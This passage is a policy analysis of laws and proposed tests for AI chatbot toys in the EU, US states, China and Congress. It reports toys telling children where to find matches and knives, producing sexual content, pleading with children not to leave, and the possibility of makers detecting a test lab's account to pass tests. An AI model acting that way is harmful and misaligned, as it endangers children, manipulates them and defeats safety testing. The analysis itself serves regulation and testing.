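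The Maryland General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, is written specifically for toys. It would let parents easily see, download and delete everything a toy had collected about their child, and stop the collection without disabling the toy's core functions. This last right would be hard to honour for a toy whose main function is conversation, because it must at least process the child's words to answer them. The bill does not require makers to alert parents about conversations, but a toy would have to switch to a "safe mode" when it received harmful input.

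China's December 2025 draft on human-like AI services went furthest. Providers would have to give guardians real-time warnings about safety risks and controls to limit a child's time, block particular characters and prevent spending. Guardians would see a summary of the child's use, not a full transcript. If a user talked explicitly about suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. This would suit a teenager on a phone better than a toddler with a plush toy. The draft also does not resolve what should happen when the guardian is the danger.

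### Can alerts replace duties on the maker?

Makers have some reason to prefer parental controls to fixed restrictions. A parent knows a child better than a company does, and a setting lets one family allow a conversation about death after a grandmother's funeral while another blocks the subject.

Spark & Stitch Institute's *ChatGPT's New Parental Controls* welcomes OpenAI's tools but objects that they leave parents to work through confusing settings that differ for every app, when companies could have made the products safer by design. A parent who wants a child to stop playing with an AI toy may also have to compete with the toy itself. When Common Sense Media's testers ignored Bondu, it sent several follow-up messages to restart the conversation. The organisation also found that none of the three toys had guardrails against attachment or dependency, so no alert would have told a parent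 about either.

Alerts are also a poor remedy for a toy's own bad answers, because software that can recognise an unsuitable reply well enough to warn a parent could usually have blocked it. A slower, more careful check after the conversation can catch replies that could not be blocked in time, but by then the child has already heard them, including, for example, where to find matches. Alerts are more useful when a child reveals something such as bullying or thoughts of self-harm, which no filter on the toy's replies could prevent.

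Even when a late check finds a bad answer, parents shouldn't be relied on to fix the problem. A father who learns that his daughter's bear explained how to light a match can take that bear away, but the maker can correct the fault in every bear it has sold.

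## Safety checks before a toy is sold

Ideally, testing would reveal that a bear explains how to light matches before any child owns the bear. Toy law already requires testing before sale for most hazards. Before a company can sell a teddy bear for two-year-olds in the United States, an outside laboratory must drop, twist and pull samples, then check whether any piece that comes off fits inside a cylinder about 32 millimetres wide, roughly the size of a small child's throat. If one does, the company cannot sell the bear for that age. The laboratory also measures lead and other harmful substances, and checks that a child cannot reach small batteries without a tool. If the bear makes sounds, the laboratory measures how loud they are but does not check what the bear says.

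Such tests work because all units of a toy are almost identical and stay that way. If the eyes of a dozen sample bears survive a strong pull, the eyes of the next 100,000 should too, as long as the factory keeps using the same thread.

An AI toy's answers vary from one chat to the next, and companies can change its software overnight. A certificate issued in March might therefore no longer describe the product in June, even though the toy looks the same.

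### The EU's new toy regulation

The EU's new toy law, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (European Parliament and Council, 2025), entered into force on 1 January 2026, but most of it applies only from 1 August 2030. Shops can keep selling toys that makers lawfully put on the market before then. The regulation covers products designed or intended for play by children under 14, so labelling a plush rabbit "13+" would not exempt it. The regulation does not cover a chatbot app with no physical toy.

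Toys must meet particular requirements on hazards such as flammability, chemicals and electricity. They must also meet a general requirement not to put users' safety or health at risk in foreseeable use, given how children behave. Lawmakers deliberately left particular requirements for AI, privacy and cybersecurity to the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and other laws. Within toy law, only the general requirement could cover what an AI toy says to a child.

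In the regulation's preamble, lawmakers ask makers to consider, where appropriate, any risk that digitally connected toys pose to mental health. A preamble guides how courts read a law but creates no duties. MediaLaws' *Talking Toys* criticises leaving mental health to the preamble and notes that the regulation gives no method for assessing the risk. The criticism is mostly fair, though two binding provisions partly address the gap. The general requirement protects "health" without limiting it to physical health, and makers of toys that fall under the AI Act must take children's particular vulnerabilities into account when they assess hazards. A regulator could build a case on those provisions but would have no agreed measure of harm.

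A company that wants to sell a talking bear in Germany in 2031 must first write a safety assessment that lists the hazards the bear may present and estimates how much children might be exposed to them. It must update the assessment when it learns something new.

The assessment also helps determine who checks the bear. If the company has applied published EU standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements identified in the assessment, it checks the bear itself. Otherwise a notified body, an outside laboratory approved by a national authority, must examine the design. Unless someone writes an EU standard for conversation by then, a company that lists "may tell a child where the matches are" as a hazard would seem to need the laboratory, while one that leaves it out could check its own toy, which rewards the less candid company. But even the company that lists the hazard might be able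 to check its own toy, because the preamble refers only to standards for the particular requirements, and none of those requirements concerns conversation.

The laboratory must review the bear's certificate when the maker changes a component, and at least every five years. A language model is arguably a component, but the drafters listed components alongside raw materials and manufacturing processes, so a maker could argue that replacing the model does not require a review. The maker would still have to keep the bear safe for as long as families could be expected to use it.

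Each toy model will also need a digital product passport, an online record that buyers can open by scanning a code on the toy. In it, the maker declares that the toy complies with the regulation and takes responsibility for its compliance. The passport must stay available for ten years, even if the company goes bankrupt, and must link to a page where people can report dangerous toys. Customs will automatically check that each imported toy has a registered passport. This should help authorities trace the seller of an unbranded toy, which is hard now. However, neither the declaration nor the customs check involves anyone talking to the toy, and the articles on the passport do not require the maker to name its language model.

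National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, have the strongest powers. An authority that has reason to think a toy is dangerous must evaluate it and can order the maker to fix it by a deadline. If the maker doesn't, the authority can ban the toy nationally or recall it. If no other country or the European Commission objects within three months, the other EU countries must act too. Authorities can act even against a toy that meets every particular requirement. They already have similar powers under the 2009 directive, so they can act before 2030 against a toy that talks to children about knives, for example.

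The regulation also bars EU countries from keeping a compliant toy off the market for reasons it covers, so a national ban on all AI toys would be hard to defend.

### When a toy's AI counts as high-risk

The AI Act's main requirements for products apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. A toy's AI is high-risk if it is either a safety component of the toy or a toy itself, and if toy law requires an outside conformity assessment.

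On the European Commission's reading, nearly every toy meets the second condition, even though makers that follow EU standards can check their own toys, so the classification depends on the first condition. The preamble to the toy regulation states that choosing to self-check does not change how the AI Act classifies the toy's AI. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this whether or not the maker checks the toy itself.

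An AI system is a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health or safety or to property, or if its malfunction would endanger any of these. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, excludes AI used solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as convenience or user assistance, but keeps the malfunction test. The table applies these rules to the AI in different toys. Only the first row is the Commission's own example.

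| What the AI does | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends music | No | A bad choice of song endangers nobody |
| Asks quiz questions or retells a fixed set of stories | Probably not | A wrong answer misinforms a child but is unlikely to cause injury |
| Holds open-ended conversations with young children | Unclear | A wrong answer could lead a child to matches or bleach |
| Blocks dangerous replies or detects signs of self-harm | Probably | Its purpose is to protect the child's health |
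| Steers a robot around a room | Probably, if a fall or collision could hurt someone | A failure could cause injury |

A toy's filter could therefore be high-risk while the language model it monitors is not. The provider defines the filter's purpose, so it has a reason to describe the filter as keeping conversation "age-appropriate" rather than safe, to avoid the high-risk classification.

For open-ended toys, the main dispute is over what counts as a failure. The Commission's draft includes incorrect outputs and requires the danger to be more than theoretical. PIRG's testers have heard several toys say where to find knives and matches, which meets that requirement. Toy makers are expected by law to anticipate how small children behave. For a toy aimed at three-year-olds, it would therefore be a weak defence to say that the danger comes from the matches, or from the adult who left them within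 reach, and that most of the Commission's examples involve machinery, vehicles or equipment that can injure people directly.

Emotional pressure is less likely to qualify. The draft includes harm to mental health, but its example is psychological trauma that significantly affects a person's ability to carry out ordinary activities. A toy bear that says "Please don't go, I'll be lonely" would rarely cause trauma that severe.

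An AI system can also be high-risk because it is itself a toy. The draft limits this rule to AI that a company sells on its own and that product law regulates directly, so it does not cover software inside a plush rabbit. A regulator could argue that the whole rabbit is one AI system, which would make almost every AI toy high-risk. MediaLaws' *Playing by the Rules* treats AI toys as high-risk in general, but the Commission's music recommender example suggests that the classification depends on what the AI does.

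Classification matters because the provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, test it before sale, keep records and monitor it afterwards. The provider and its model supplier must also agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This requirement would help small toy makers, though it might lead some suppliers to refuse to serve them.

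These rules do not apply yet. According to a June document from the Council of the EU (2026), the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than the Act originally set. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, lists toys among these products. Systems already on the market by that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so companies have a reason to launch toys early. The rules start earlier, on 2 December 2027, for toys that infer a child's emotions from their face or voice, because the Act lists emotion recognition separately.

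The 2026 amendments also require the Commission to identify product laws that already protect people to the same standard as the AI Act, so that companies do not have to meet overlapping requirements. The toy regulation contains few protections that could replace the AI Act's, because its drafters left the regulation of AI to that act.

### US toy testing

In the United States, Congress made a private toy safety standard, ASTM F963, mandatory in 2008. Manufacturers, laboratories, consumer groups and officials write the standard together through ASTM International. It covers physical hazards such as sharp edges, magnets and noise. A company must have children's toys tested by a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) accepts, and certify that they pass. It must repeat the tests periodically while it keeps making the toy, and after any significant change to the design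 or materials.

An AI toy's plush and battery compartment must pass the same tests as any other toy's, but its chatbot is exempt from child-safety testing. The Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth-Murkowski Bipartisan Bill to Protect Children from Dangers of AI Toys* (2026) overstates this by describing AI chatbot toys as exempt from any such testing.

Senators Amy Klobuchar, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey wrote to the CPSC in January 2026. In her office's announcement, *Klobuchar, Cantwell, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys*, Klobuchar urged the agency to protect children from the risks of AI products. Acting chairman Peter Feldman replied in February that the agency was neither equipped nor authorised to evaluate mental, emotional or psychological harm. The law partly supports his position, because it defines a risk of injury as "a risk of death, personal injury, or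 serious or frequent illness".

MediaLaws quotes the CPSC as also excluding physical harm "not proximately caused by a product's physical characteristics or operation". On that view, the CPSC might not act even if a child burned herself after her talking bear explained how to light a match. But it is hard to see why the bear's speech would not count as part of its "operation".

ASTM could add requirements for what toys say in conversation without waiting for Congress. When it revises the toy standard, the new version becomes mandatory after 180 days unless the CPSC finds that the change does not improve safety. If the CPSC considers psychological harm outside its remit, it might well reject rules on emotional manipulation. It would have more trouble rejecting a rule against telling toddlers where to find bleach, because that rule addresses physical injury.

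### Maryland's failed bill

Maryland's HB 1261, which failed in 2026, would have regulated AI toys without banning them. It remains a useful model because it puts a whole set of duties in one place.

A manufacturer would have had to assess each toy's foreseeable risks before selling it in the state, every year after that, and after any significant change to its AI features. The last requirement addresses the weakness of a one-off certificate, which would not cover later changes. Each toy would have carried a label stating, directly or through a scannable code, that it uses AI and what data it collects. The manufacturer would also have had to publish a plain-language summary of the risks and any test results.

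The bill would have limited companies to the minimum data a toy needs for its main functions, required them to encrypt it, and barred them from keeping it for more than 12 months unless a parent agreed again. The 12-month limit is clearer than COPPA's. Curio's policy on transcripts would have met it, but Miko's would not. After a breach or suspected breach, a company would have had 48 hours to tell the parents it could readily identify, a right Bondu's customers did not have.

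Companies would not have been allowed to market a toy as an emotional companion or a substitute for a parent. A review panel in the attorney general's office would have audited toys independently. Each violation could have cost up to $50,000 and led to a mandatory recall.

Some of the bill's wording would have caused problems. It barred manufacturers from transferring a child's data to any third party, with no exception for companies that help run the toy. Read literally, this would have stopped a toy from sending a child's question to another company's language model. The bill's "safe mode" would have locked or restricted a toy after harmful input but also after "unknown" input, which two-year-olds often produce. The bill also counted anyone who sold a toy in the state as a manufacturer, so a local shop might have needed its own safety assessment.

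In the assessment, a company had to describe the risks and outline how it would reduce them, but it did not have to test the toy or meet a pass mark. The bill also banned unsuitable content outright, so a single bad reply could have broken the law and led to a recall, even if the company had written a careful assessment. Companies would have had no way of knowing in advance how reliable their toys had to be.

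### Federal bills

Senators Tammy Duckworth and Lisa Murkowski introduced a federal bill on 29 July 2026, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved it a week later. Under the revised text of the U.S. Senate's *Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act of 2026* (2026), the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine would study how AI toys affect children's physical, mental, emotional and social health, and how many families use parental controls. Within two years of the bill becoming law, the FTC and the CPSC would send Congress a joint plan that could recommend new standards or regular independent reviews.

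The bill would not set a test or impose any duty on toy makers. It gives the National Academies six months to begin the study but no deadline for finishing it, so the agencies' plan could be due to Congress before the study is done. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The Office of Congressman Blake Moore's *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (2026) describes a simpler House bill, which would prohibit anyone from making, importing or selling children's toys with AI chatbots. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Children's Toy Safety Act* (2026) defines a chatbot as technology that uses AI or machine learning to hold interactive conversations. This definition could cover even a scripted doll like Hello Barbie, which used speech recognition. The Senate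 bill excludes scripted replies and teaching products that cannot discuss anything outside their curriculum.

### Industry and Chinese standards

*AI in Toys*, a March 2026 update from the Toy Association, the US industry's trade body, reported more than 100 AI-related bills in over 30 states since December, many of which could affect children's devices. A voluntary industry code could spare companies from meeting dozens of different state rules, and a trade body can revise its guidance faster than a legislature can amend a law. But the guidance binds only companies that choose to follow it, and the anonymous marketplace sellers behind many AI toys have little reason to do so.

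China's mandatory toy standard, GB 6675, covers mechanical, fire and chemical hazards, much like its Western counterparts. The closest Chinese rules for a toy's conversation are general requirements for chatbots. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document requiring providers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. People must review the answers to at least 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and find at least 90% acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. A recommended national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

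A toy test could borrow a lot from this. It sets numerical pass marks and penalises a model for refusing too much, which matters when a frightened child needs an answer. But a 90% pass mark would be far too low for a plush bear, and many of the listed risks concern political content. Testing with single questions also reveals little about how a toy behaves after an hour of conversation.

### What a workable test would include

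A good test would reflect how children speak. Laboratories could record children, with their parents' consent, asking ordinary questions, including mispronunciations and unfinished sentences, then play the recordings to the toy through a loudspeaker. This would test the microphone and speech recognition as well as the language model, without exposing a child to the replies. To test conversations that change with the toy's replies, a laboratory could have another language model play the child. These simulated conversations can run for hours, but the model may sound like an adult's idea of a four-year-old, so researchers would need to compare its speech regularly with transcripts of real children.

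Test conversations would have to be long, because short tests missed Kumma's worst behaviour. Some should last an hour, and others should continue over several days with the toy's memory switched on. The laboratory should count failures per conversation, not per reply, because one bad answer makes the next more likely.

The number of test conversations needed depends on how rare serious failures must be. If a toy gets through 3,000 conversations without one, a tester can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. At half an hour each, those conversations take 1,500 hours, which 20 toys running day and night could finish in just over three days. If one conversation had a serious failure, the tester would need about 4,700 conversations in total to have the same confidence.

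Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 conversations would mean about one serious failure a year for a child who talks to the toy three times a day. For the worst failures, such as explicit sexual content, a limit of 1 in 100,000 would make more sense, but proving it takes 300,000 conversations without a failure. A laboratory could run that many only by sending text directly to the toy's software and leaving out the speech. These figures also assume that the test conversations resemble those of real children. A laboratory would need a separate set of deliberately difficult conversations, with its own pass mark, because nobody knows how often children have such conversations.

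Software would have to grade most of the toy's replies, with people checking everything it flags and a sample of the rest. The grading would need a published standard for each age group. Almost everyone would agree that a toy must not tell a four-year-old where the knives are, but parents disagree about how it should answer a child who asks whether God is real. A toy should fail automatically only for the first kind of answer. Companies should be free to decide how their toys handle the second kind of question, provided they tell parents what they decided.

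Some tests of emotional manipulation would be easy to run. A tester can say goodbye to a toy 500 times, in different words and moods, and count how often it pleads, sulks or changes the subject. Other tests could check whether the toy asks a child to keep secrets, and how it responds when a child says "I'm scared when Daddy shouts." These tests would detect manipulative or unsafe responses but could not measure a child's attachment to the toy, which might take months to develop.

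The laboratory should publish the subjects it tests but keep the exact questions secret and change them often. Otherwise a company could fix the toy's answers to the known questions and little else. The laboratory should also buy the toy from a shop and set it up as an ordinary family would. Any toy maker can send a laboratory an unusually good sample, but this is much easier with an AI toy, because a company that knows which account belongs to the laboratory could apply a stricter filter to that account alone.

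A certificate should apply to an exact combination of language model version, system prompt, filter settings and memory rules. If the maker changes the model, it should repeat the whole test before the new version reaches any child. For a small change to the prompt, a shorter automatic test overnight might be enough. Many model suppliers let business customers stay on a dated version for a while, which would give a toy maker time to test the next one. A company that uses a supplier's "latest" version could not hold a certificate, because its toy might change without its knowledge.

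The cost of testing would be a bigger burden for a start-up than for Mattel, but the automated parts would get cheaper with use, and a laboratory could reuse its recordings and simulated children for hundreds of toys. A pass might also reassure parents more than it should, so the certificate could state the failure rate the test was able to rule out, such as "fewer than 1 serious failure in 1,000 conversations", instead of carrying a seal with the word "safe".

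## State bans on chatbot toys, and the case for and against them

No laboratory offers a test like that, and California and New York have not waited for one before banning the sale of toys with certain kinds of chatbot for a fixed number of years. California's ban starts on 1 January 2027 and New York's on 22 February 2027, so neither affects Christmas 2026. Governor Hochul used the signing of New York's ban to warn parents that some toys on sale could harm their children (Hughes, 2026, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*).

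### California's ban

State Senator Steve Padilla wrote SB 867, as well as SB 243 and SB 1119. SB 867 passed the Senate unanimously and the Assembly 74 to 1, according to the California State Senate's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026.

SB 867 bans making, selling or exchanging a toy that includes a companion chatbot, keeping one in stock for sale, or offering one to a retailer. It defines a toy as any physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for children under 16 to play with. The ban lapses on 1 January 2031 unless lawmakers extend it.

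"Companion chatbot" has the same meaning as in SB 243, which covers human-like chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship. The definition excludes customer service bots, video game characters that can talk only about the game, and voice-assistant speakers that form no relationship. It has no exception for educational toys.

The version of the bill that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in June covered products "designed or intended by the manufacturer" for children under 18. Under that wording, a maker could have avoided the ban by printing "18+" on a plush rabbit and leaving online sellers to advertise it for toddlers. Lawmakers have since added the word "marketed", so advertising a toy for children is enough to bring it under the ban. They also lowered the age limit from 18 to 16.

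Anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" can sue for a court order, legal fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A parent who bought a banned toy might claim its price as the injury. If courts accept that, a class action by 5,000 buyers could cost a company $5 million. Otherwise, few families will have a case. The state gets no new penalty to impose, but public prosecutors could probably seek up to $2,500 per violation under California's general law against unlawful business practices.

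Families may keep and use the toys they already have. Buying a toy is not an offence either, so a parent can still buy one in Nevada. But the ban applies to any "person" and has no exception for second-hand sales or research. Read literally, it would stop a parent from selling an old AI toy online or a university laboratory from building one for a study.

### New York's ban

State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the New York bill, S.9408, in March 2026, and Hochul signed it on 24 November. The amended text published by the New York State Senate, S.9408A, bans making, distributing, selling or holding for sale any "chatbot toy" in the state. A chatbot toy is an "AI companion" embedded in or integrated with a children's toy. The ban takes effect 90 days after signing and expires five years later, in February 2032. The start date, duration and penalty reported at the signing match this text,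 but New York legislators often pass agreed changes to a newly signed law in the following session, so some details may change.

The bill's definition combines two terms from other laws. "Children's toy" comes from a federal law on chemicals in plastic, where, in the copy published by GovInfo, it covers products that the manufacturer designed or intended for children 12 or younger to play with. "AI companion" comes from the companion chatbot law that New York has applied since November 2025.

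Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* contains the older, more demanding definition. It defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions and the user's preferences, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Because the definition joins these criteria with "and", a toy that meets only two of them is not an AI companion, and shops can still sell it.

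This creates an odd overlap with the law on unsafe chatbot features that Hochul signed in October. From 1 January 2027, that law forbids chatbots to ask minors unprompted questions about their feelings. A toy that complies will no longer ask them, so the sales ban won't cover it when the ban takes effect seven weeks later. Read literally, the ban covers only toys that already break the earlier law.

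A court might avoid this result, since judges are reluctant to read a new law as nearly pointless. The attorney general could also argue that a toy should be judged by its design, and that a language model told to be a caring friend will ask "Are you sad today?" regardless of the policy. The ban would then still be useful, because the attorney general can act when a company is about to sell such a toy, without waiting for a child to hear the question.

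### Five products under both laws

The table assumes that each product uses a language model to hold open-ended conversations, and that the bear and the clip are for children aged three and over.

| Product | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Plush bear that remembers its owner | Banned | Banned if it also asks uninvited questions about feelings and discusses personal matters |
| The same bear without memory | Probably allowed, but arguable | Probably allowed |
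| Chatbot clip for an ordinary stuffed animal | Banned if it remembers the child | Banned on the same conditions as the bear with memory |
| Smart speaker with a children's mode | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Talking robot pet labelled 14 and over | Banned if it remembers its owner | Depends on whether the label is reasonable |

The bear without memory is the hardest case in California. A bear that doesn't remember a child from one day to the next can hardly "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". But the definition introduces that phrase with "including", so a family's lawyer could argue that sustaining a relationship is one example of meeting social needs and not a requirement. The exception for smart speakers supports this reading, because lawmakers would not have needed to exempt speakers that form no relationship if the definition already excluded them.

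New York's text is clearer because its ban expressly applies only to toys that remember earlier sessions. If FoloToy keeps no long-term chat history, as the company says, the ban may not cover its bear Kumma, whose answers about matches and sex the California committee quoted at length.

Lawmakers justified both bans largely with examples of toys giving unsuitable answers, but the laws' definitions depend on whether a toy builds a relationship. A toy bear with no memory can explain how to light a match just as well as one that knows the child's name. The definitions are much better suited to concerns about emotional influence.

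A clip such as BubblePal is a physical product that children play with, so the clip itself counts as a toy in California. In New York, calling the clip an accessory to a stuffed animal would not help a seller much, since the chatbot would then be "integrated with" the animal, which is a toy. A phone app with no physical toy falls outside both laws.

The smart speaker is not covered, mainly because people don't buy it for play. A speaker shaped like a dragon and sold for children's bedrooms would come closer to being covered. If its assistant remembered the child and chatted about her day, it would also lose California's exception for speakers. Gounardes seems to have had a wide range of devices in mind. New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026) includes "voice-activated devices" among chatbot toys, although the bill's text does not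 mention them.

The states' different age limits could lead to different results for the robot pet. A label of 14 and over puts it within California's ban, which covers toys for children under 16. In New York the label may take the pet outside the ban, but federal law counts a manufacturer's age label only if it is reasonable. The CPSC also looks at packaging, advertising and whether consumers generally see the product as one for children of 12 or younger. A furry robot that purrs when a toddler hugs it might therefore count as a children's product despite its label. Mattel could perhaps sell its planned 13+ OpenAI products in New York but would have to wait until 2031 in California.

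Neither law deals clearly with software updates. A company could sell a simple talking rabbit in March that has no memory and can't hold personal conversations, then add both features through the app in April. The toy would not have included a banned chatbot when it was sold. A regulator would have to argue that the company built the rabbit for the later version.

### Can New York fine a shop?

S.9408A prohibits anyone from selling a chatbot toy, but its enforcement clause lets the attorney general sue only an "operator", defined as a business that "operates or provides an AI companion in a children's toy". Curio clearly qualifies because it runs the service behind its toys. A toy shop doesn't operate an AI companion, so the attorney general could sue it only if selling a chatbot toy counts as "providing" an AI companion.

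The attorney general could fairly argue that it does. A ban on holding toys for sale would achieve little if nobody could enforce it against the businesses that hold them. Hughes reports that the law applies to online and physical retailers, and JD Supra's *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* notes that New York's existing companion law also counts providers as operators.

The shop could answer that the bill's definition of a "user" lists operators, sellers, resellers and distributors separately, so the drafters knew the difference. The bill's history also supports the shop. The original New York State Senate version let the attorney general sue any person or firm that broke the law, and the amendment replaced "any person or firm" with "operator". Courts often treat such a change as deliberate, and they tend to read penalty clauses narrowly. On the wording alone, the shop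 seems to have the better case.

The attorney general could also use New York's Executive Law, which allows the office to sue any business for repeated illegal conduct and seek a court order to stop it and repay customers. But this would not bring the toy law's penalty of up to $15,000 a day for each violation, or up to $450,000 for a single violation lasting 30 days. The gap matters most for obscure brands, whose operators may be abroad and ignore a New York judgment, while the shop or marketplace that sold the toy is easier for the state to reach.

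### The study that New York dropped

Supporters of both bans describe them as a pause to give experts time to work out proper rules. The original New York bill would have required four state offices, including the attorney general and the commissioner of mental health, to report within four years on fifteen subjects. The subjects included the toys' educational value, children's attachment to them, how many parents use the controls, and whether companies use recordings to train AI.

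The amended bill doesn't provide for a study, although the 2 June statement from Gounardes's office described the ban as lasting while a task force investigated the risks. California's law doesn't require research either. State agencies can still study AI toys, but no one is legally required to do so during the pause.

A study that follows children for several years would have to begin early in 2027 to inform a decision in 2030. If no one funds such a study, California's lawmakers will have to choose between extending the ban and letting the toys return with much the same evidence they had in 2026.

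### The case for a pause

Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored SB 867, told the California committee that companion chatbots are designed to build relationships through engagement, memory and persuasion. It argued that young children often think a talking machine has human knowledge and intentions, and so trust it when it is wrong. It also said that research and safeguards have not kept up, and that a temporary ban would give experts time to write standards.

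The American Academy of Pediatrics' California branch argued that children learn to talk and manage their feelings through other people and imaginative play, and that a toy that imitates affection may draw them into depending on it. Much of its evidence concerned older users. For example, it cited a commentary in *JAMA Network Open* on adolescents, a third of whom reported using AI companions for social interaction. That is a good reason to worry about teenagers, but weak evidence about whether a four-year-old will become dependent on a toy.

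Fairplay and its allies rely on the precautionary principle, the idea that a seller should show a product is safe before people use it. They argue that regulators otherwise end up withdrawing toys one at a time after something has gone wrong. R.J. Cross of PIRG takes a milder position. In a statement quoted in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of "Chucky"-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026), Cross urged caution and said there was no consensus on how, or whether, AI should be in children's lives.

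The precautionary argument is strongest for the youngest children. A child who is three when California's ban begins will be seven when it ends. She would go without a talking toy during that time, but if years of nightly conversation with a machine did impair how she gets on with people, she could not repeat those years. However, every new product lacks evidence at first, and the same reasoning would have kept audiobooks away from toddlers. The case for treating AI toys differently has to rest on what testers have already heard them do, such as pleading with a child to stay.

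The principle is weaker for a fifteen-year-old. From January, Californians of that age will still be able to talk to ChatGPT for hours on a phone, but shops will be barred from selling toys that do much the same thing.

### The case against

The Civil Justice Association of California, which campaigns against what it considers excessive lawsuits, objected that the bill defined toys too broadly. It feared that the bill would cover interactive products that nobody thinks of as toys, and that unclear rules would mainly produce litigation. Lawmakers partly addressed this by limiting the final text to physical products for under-16s. But they did not limit it to products made *primarily* for children, so it is still unclear whether the bill covers a desk robot that both adults and teenagers enjoy.

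The California Retailers Association asked that shops be liable only when they knowingly sell a banned toy. Its concern is reasonable, because a toy may be labelled "AI friend" with nothing on the box about whether the chatbot remembers anything. Lawmakers did not add the word "knowingly". The association cited as precedent a California warranty law that imposes heavier penalties on sellers who knowingly break it. That law supports higher penalties for knowing violations, but not exempting all other sellers from liability. A large retailer can also ask its supplier what the chatbot does, and Walmart and Amazon already screen AI toys in some way. A corner shop has less power to demand answers and might stop stocking talking toys altogether.

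The Toy Association opposes moratoriums and supports studying the toys instead, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026), and it is drafting its own safety guidelines. A state could order both a study and a ban, as New York's first draft did. The association's case is stronger if a ban makes research harder. Scientists who want to compare children with and without AI toys need families who own them. They could recruit in other states or follow children who already have one, but both groups will shrink or change as sales stop. California's ban on manufacture also has no exception for prototypes.

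Opponents can also point to lost benefits, such as reading practice for children who are too anxious to read aloud to a person. The American Academy of Pediatrics' California branch has said that SB 867 does not prohibit educational technologies. That is true of a reading toy that asks set questions, but less certain for one that has a name and a personality and remembers a child's earlier mistakes. A cautious company may not want to sell such a toy before a court has settled the question.

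Companies can fix some faults without a ban. FoloToy did so with Kumma, and Giella reports that PIRG found Miko 3 less likely than before to protest when testers ended a conversation. But publicity alone did not fix Alilo's rabbit. Maryland's failed bill, which included audits and recalls, might have addressed toys like Alilo's while letting better ones stay on sale.

Bans could hurt families who already own an AI toy, a drawback that has received little attention. These toys depend on their maker's servers and security updates, and a small company that can no longer sell in two of the largest states may run out of money. Neither law requires a maker to keep existing toys working or to delete children's data if it closes. Owners of Embodied's robot Moxie faced the same problem in 2024, when the company failed although no ban was in place.

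Other states have mostly chosen to regulate rather than ban. The Toy Association's *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* (2026) counted at least ten states that passed laws on companion chatbots or similar technology in the first five months of the year. But Giella reports that a bill in the Pennsylvania House proposes a three-year moratorium on chatbot toys.

### Could a court strike the bans down?

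On 26 November, two days after Hochul signed the New York law, The Dispute Index listed a possible legal challenge by the industry as an unknown. A company that sued would probably argue first that the law violates free speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. It held that games are protected speech and that the state had not shown a direct link between violent games and harm to children.

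The older law let parents buy violent games for their children, but SB 867 bans the sale of AI toys even to parents who want them. The evidence that AI toys cause lasting harm is also weaker than the evidence the Supreme Court found inadequate for games. If a court applied the same test, the ban would probably be struck down.

The states would reply that they are regulating a product, not a message. They would argue that nobody writes or approves a toy's replies before a child hears them, as people do with a video game's script, and that the bans apply regardless of topic. The federal judge in Florida who let the lawsuit against Character.AI proceed in 2025 was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. But the bans apply only to systems that have "human-like responses" or ask emotional questions, so their scope depends partly on what the toy says, and a company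 would use that to argue that they regulate speech.

A court could also take a middle course and treat the bans as product rules that incidentally affect speech. The state would then have to show that it has an important interest, and protecting young children certainly qualifies. It would also have to show that the ban does not restrict much more speech than necessary. A company would cite the Maryland bill as evidence that a state can protect children without banning the toys.

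Opponents have a weaker argument that federal law overrides the bans. The Consumer Product Safety Act prevents states from setting their own requirements for a risk that a federal safety standard already covers, unless the state and federal requirements are identical. No federal toy standard covers conversation, and the CPSC's acting chairman has written that the agency has no authority over psychological harm, so a toy maker would struggle to argue that the federal government already regulates the problem. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law, however, and this one said that the national law it called for should not override state protections for children.

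Companies might also argue that two states are dictating what toy makers elsewhere can produce. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in tight confinement, even though most of that pork came from other states. California may therefore set rules for goods sold within its borders. Whether it can regulate a factory in Shenzhen that ships nothing to the state is a separate question, and SB 867, unlike New York's law, does not include the words "in this state."

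### What the marketplaces did

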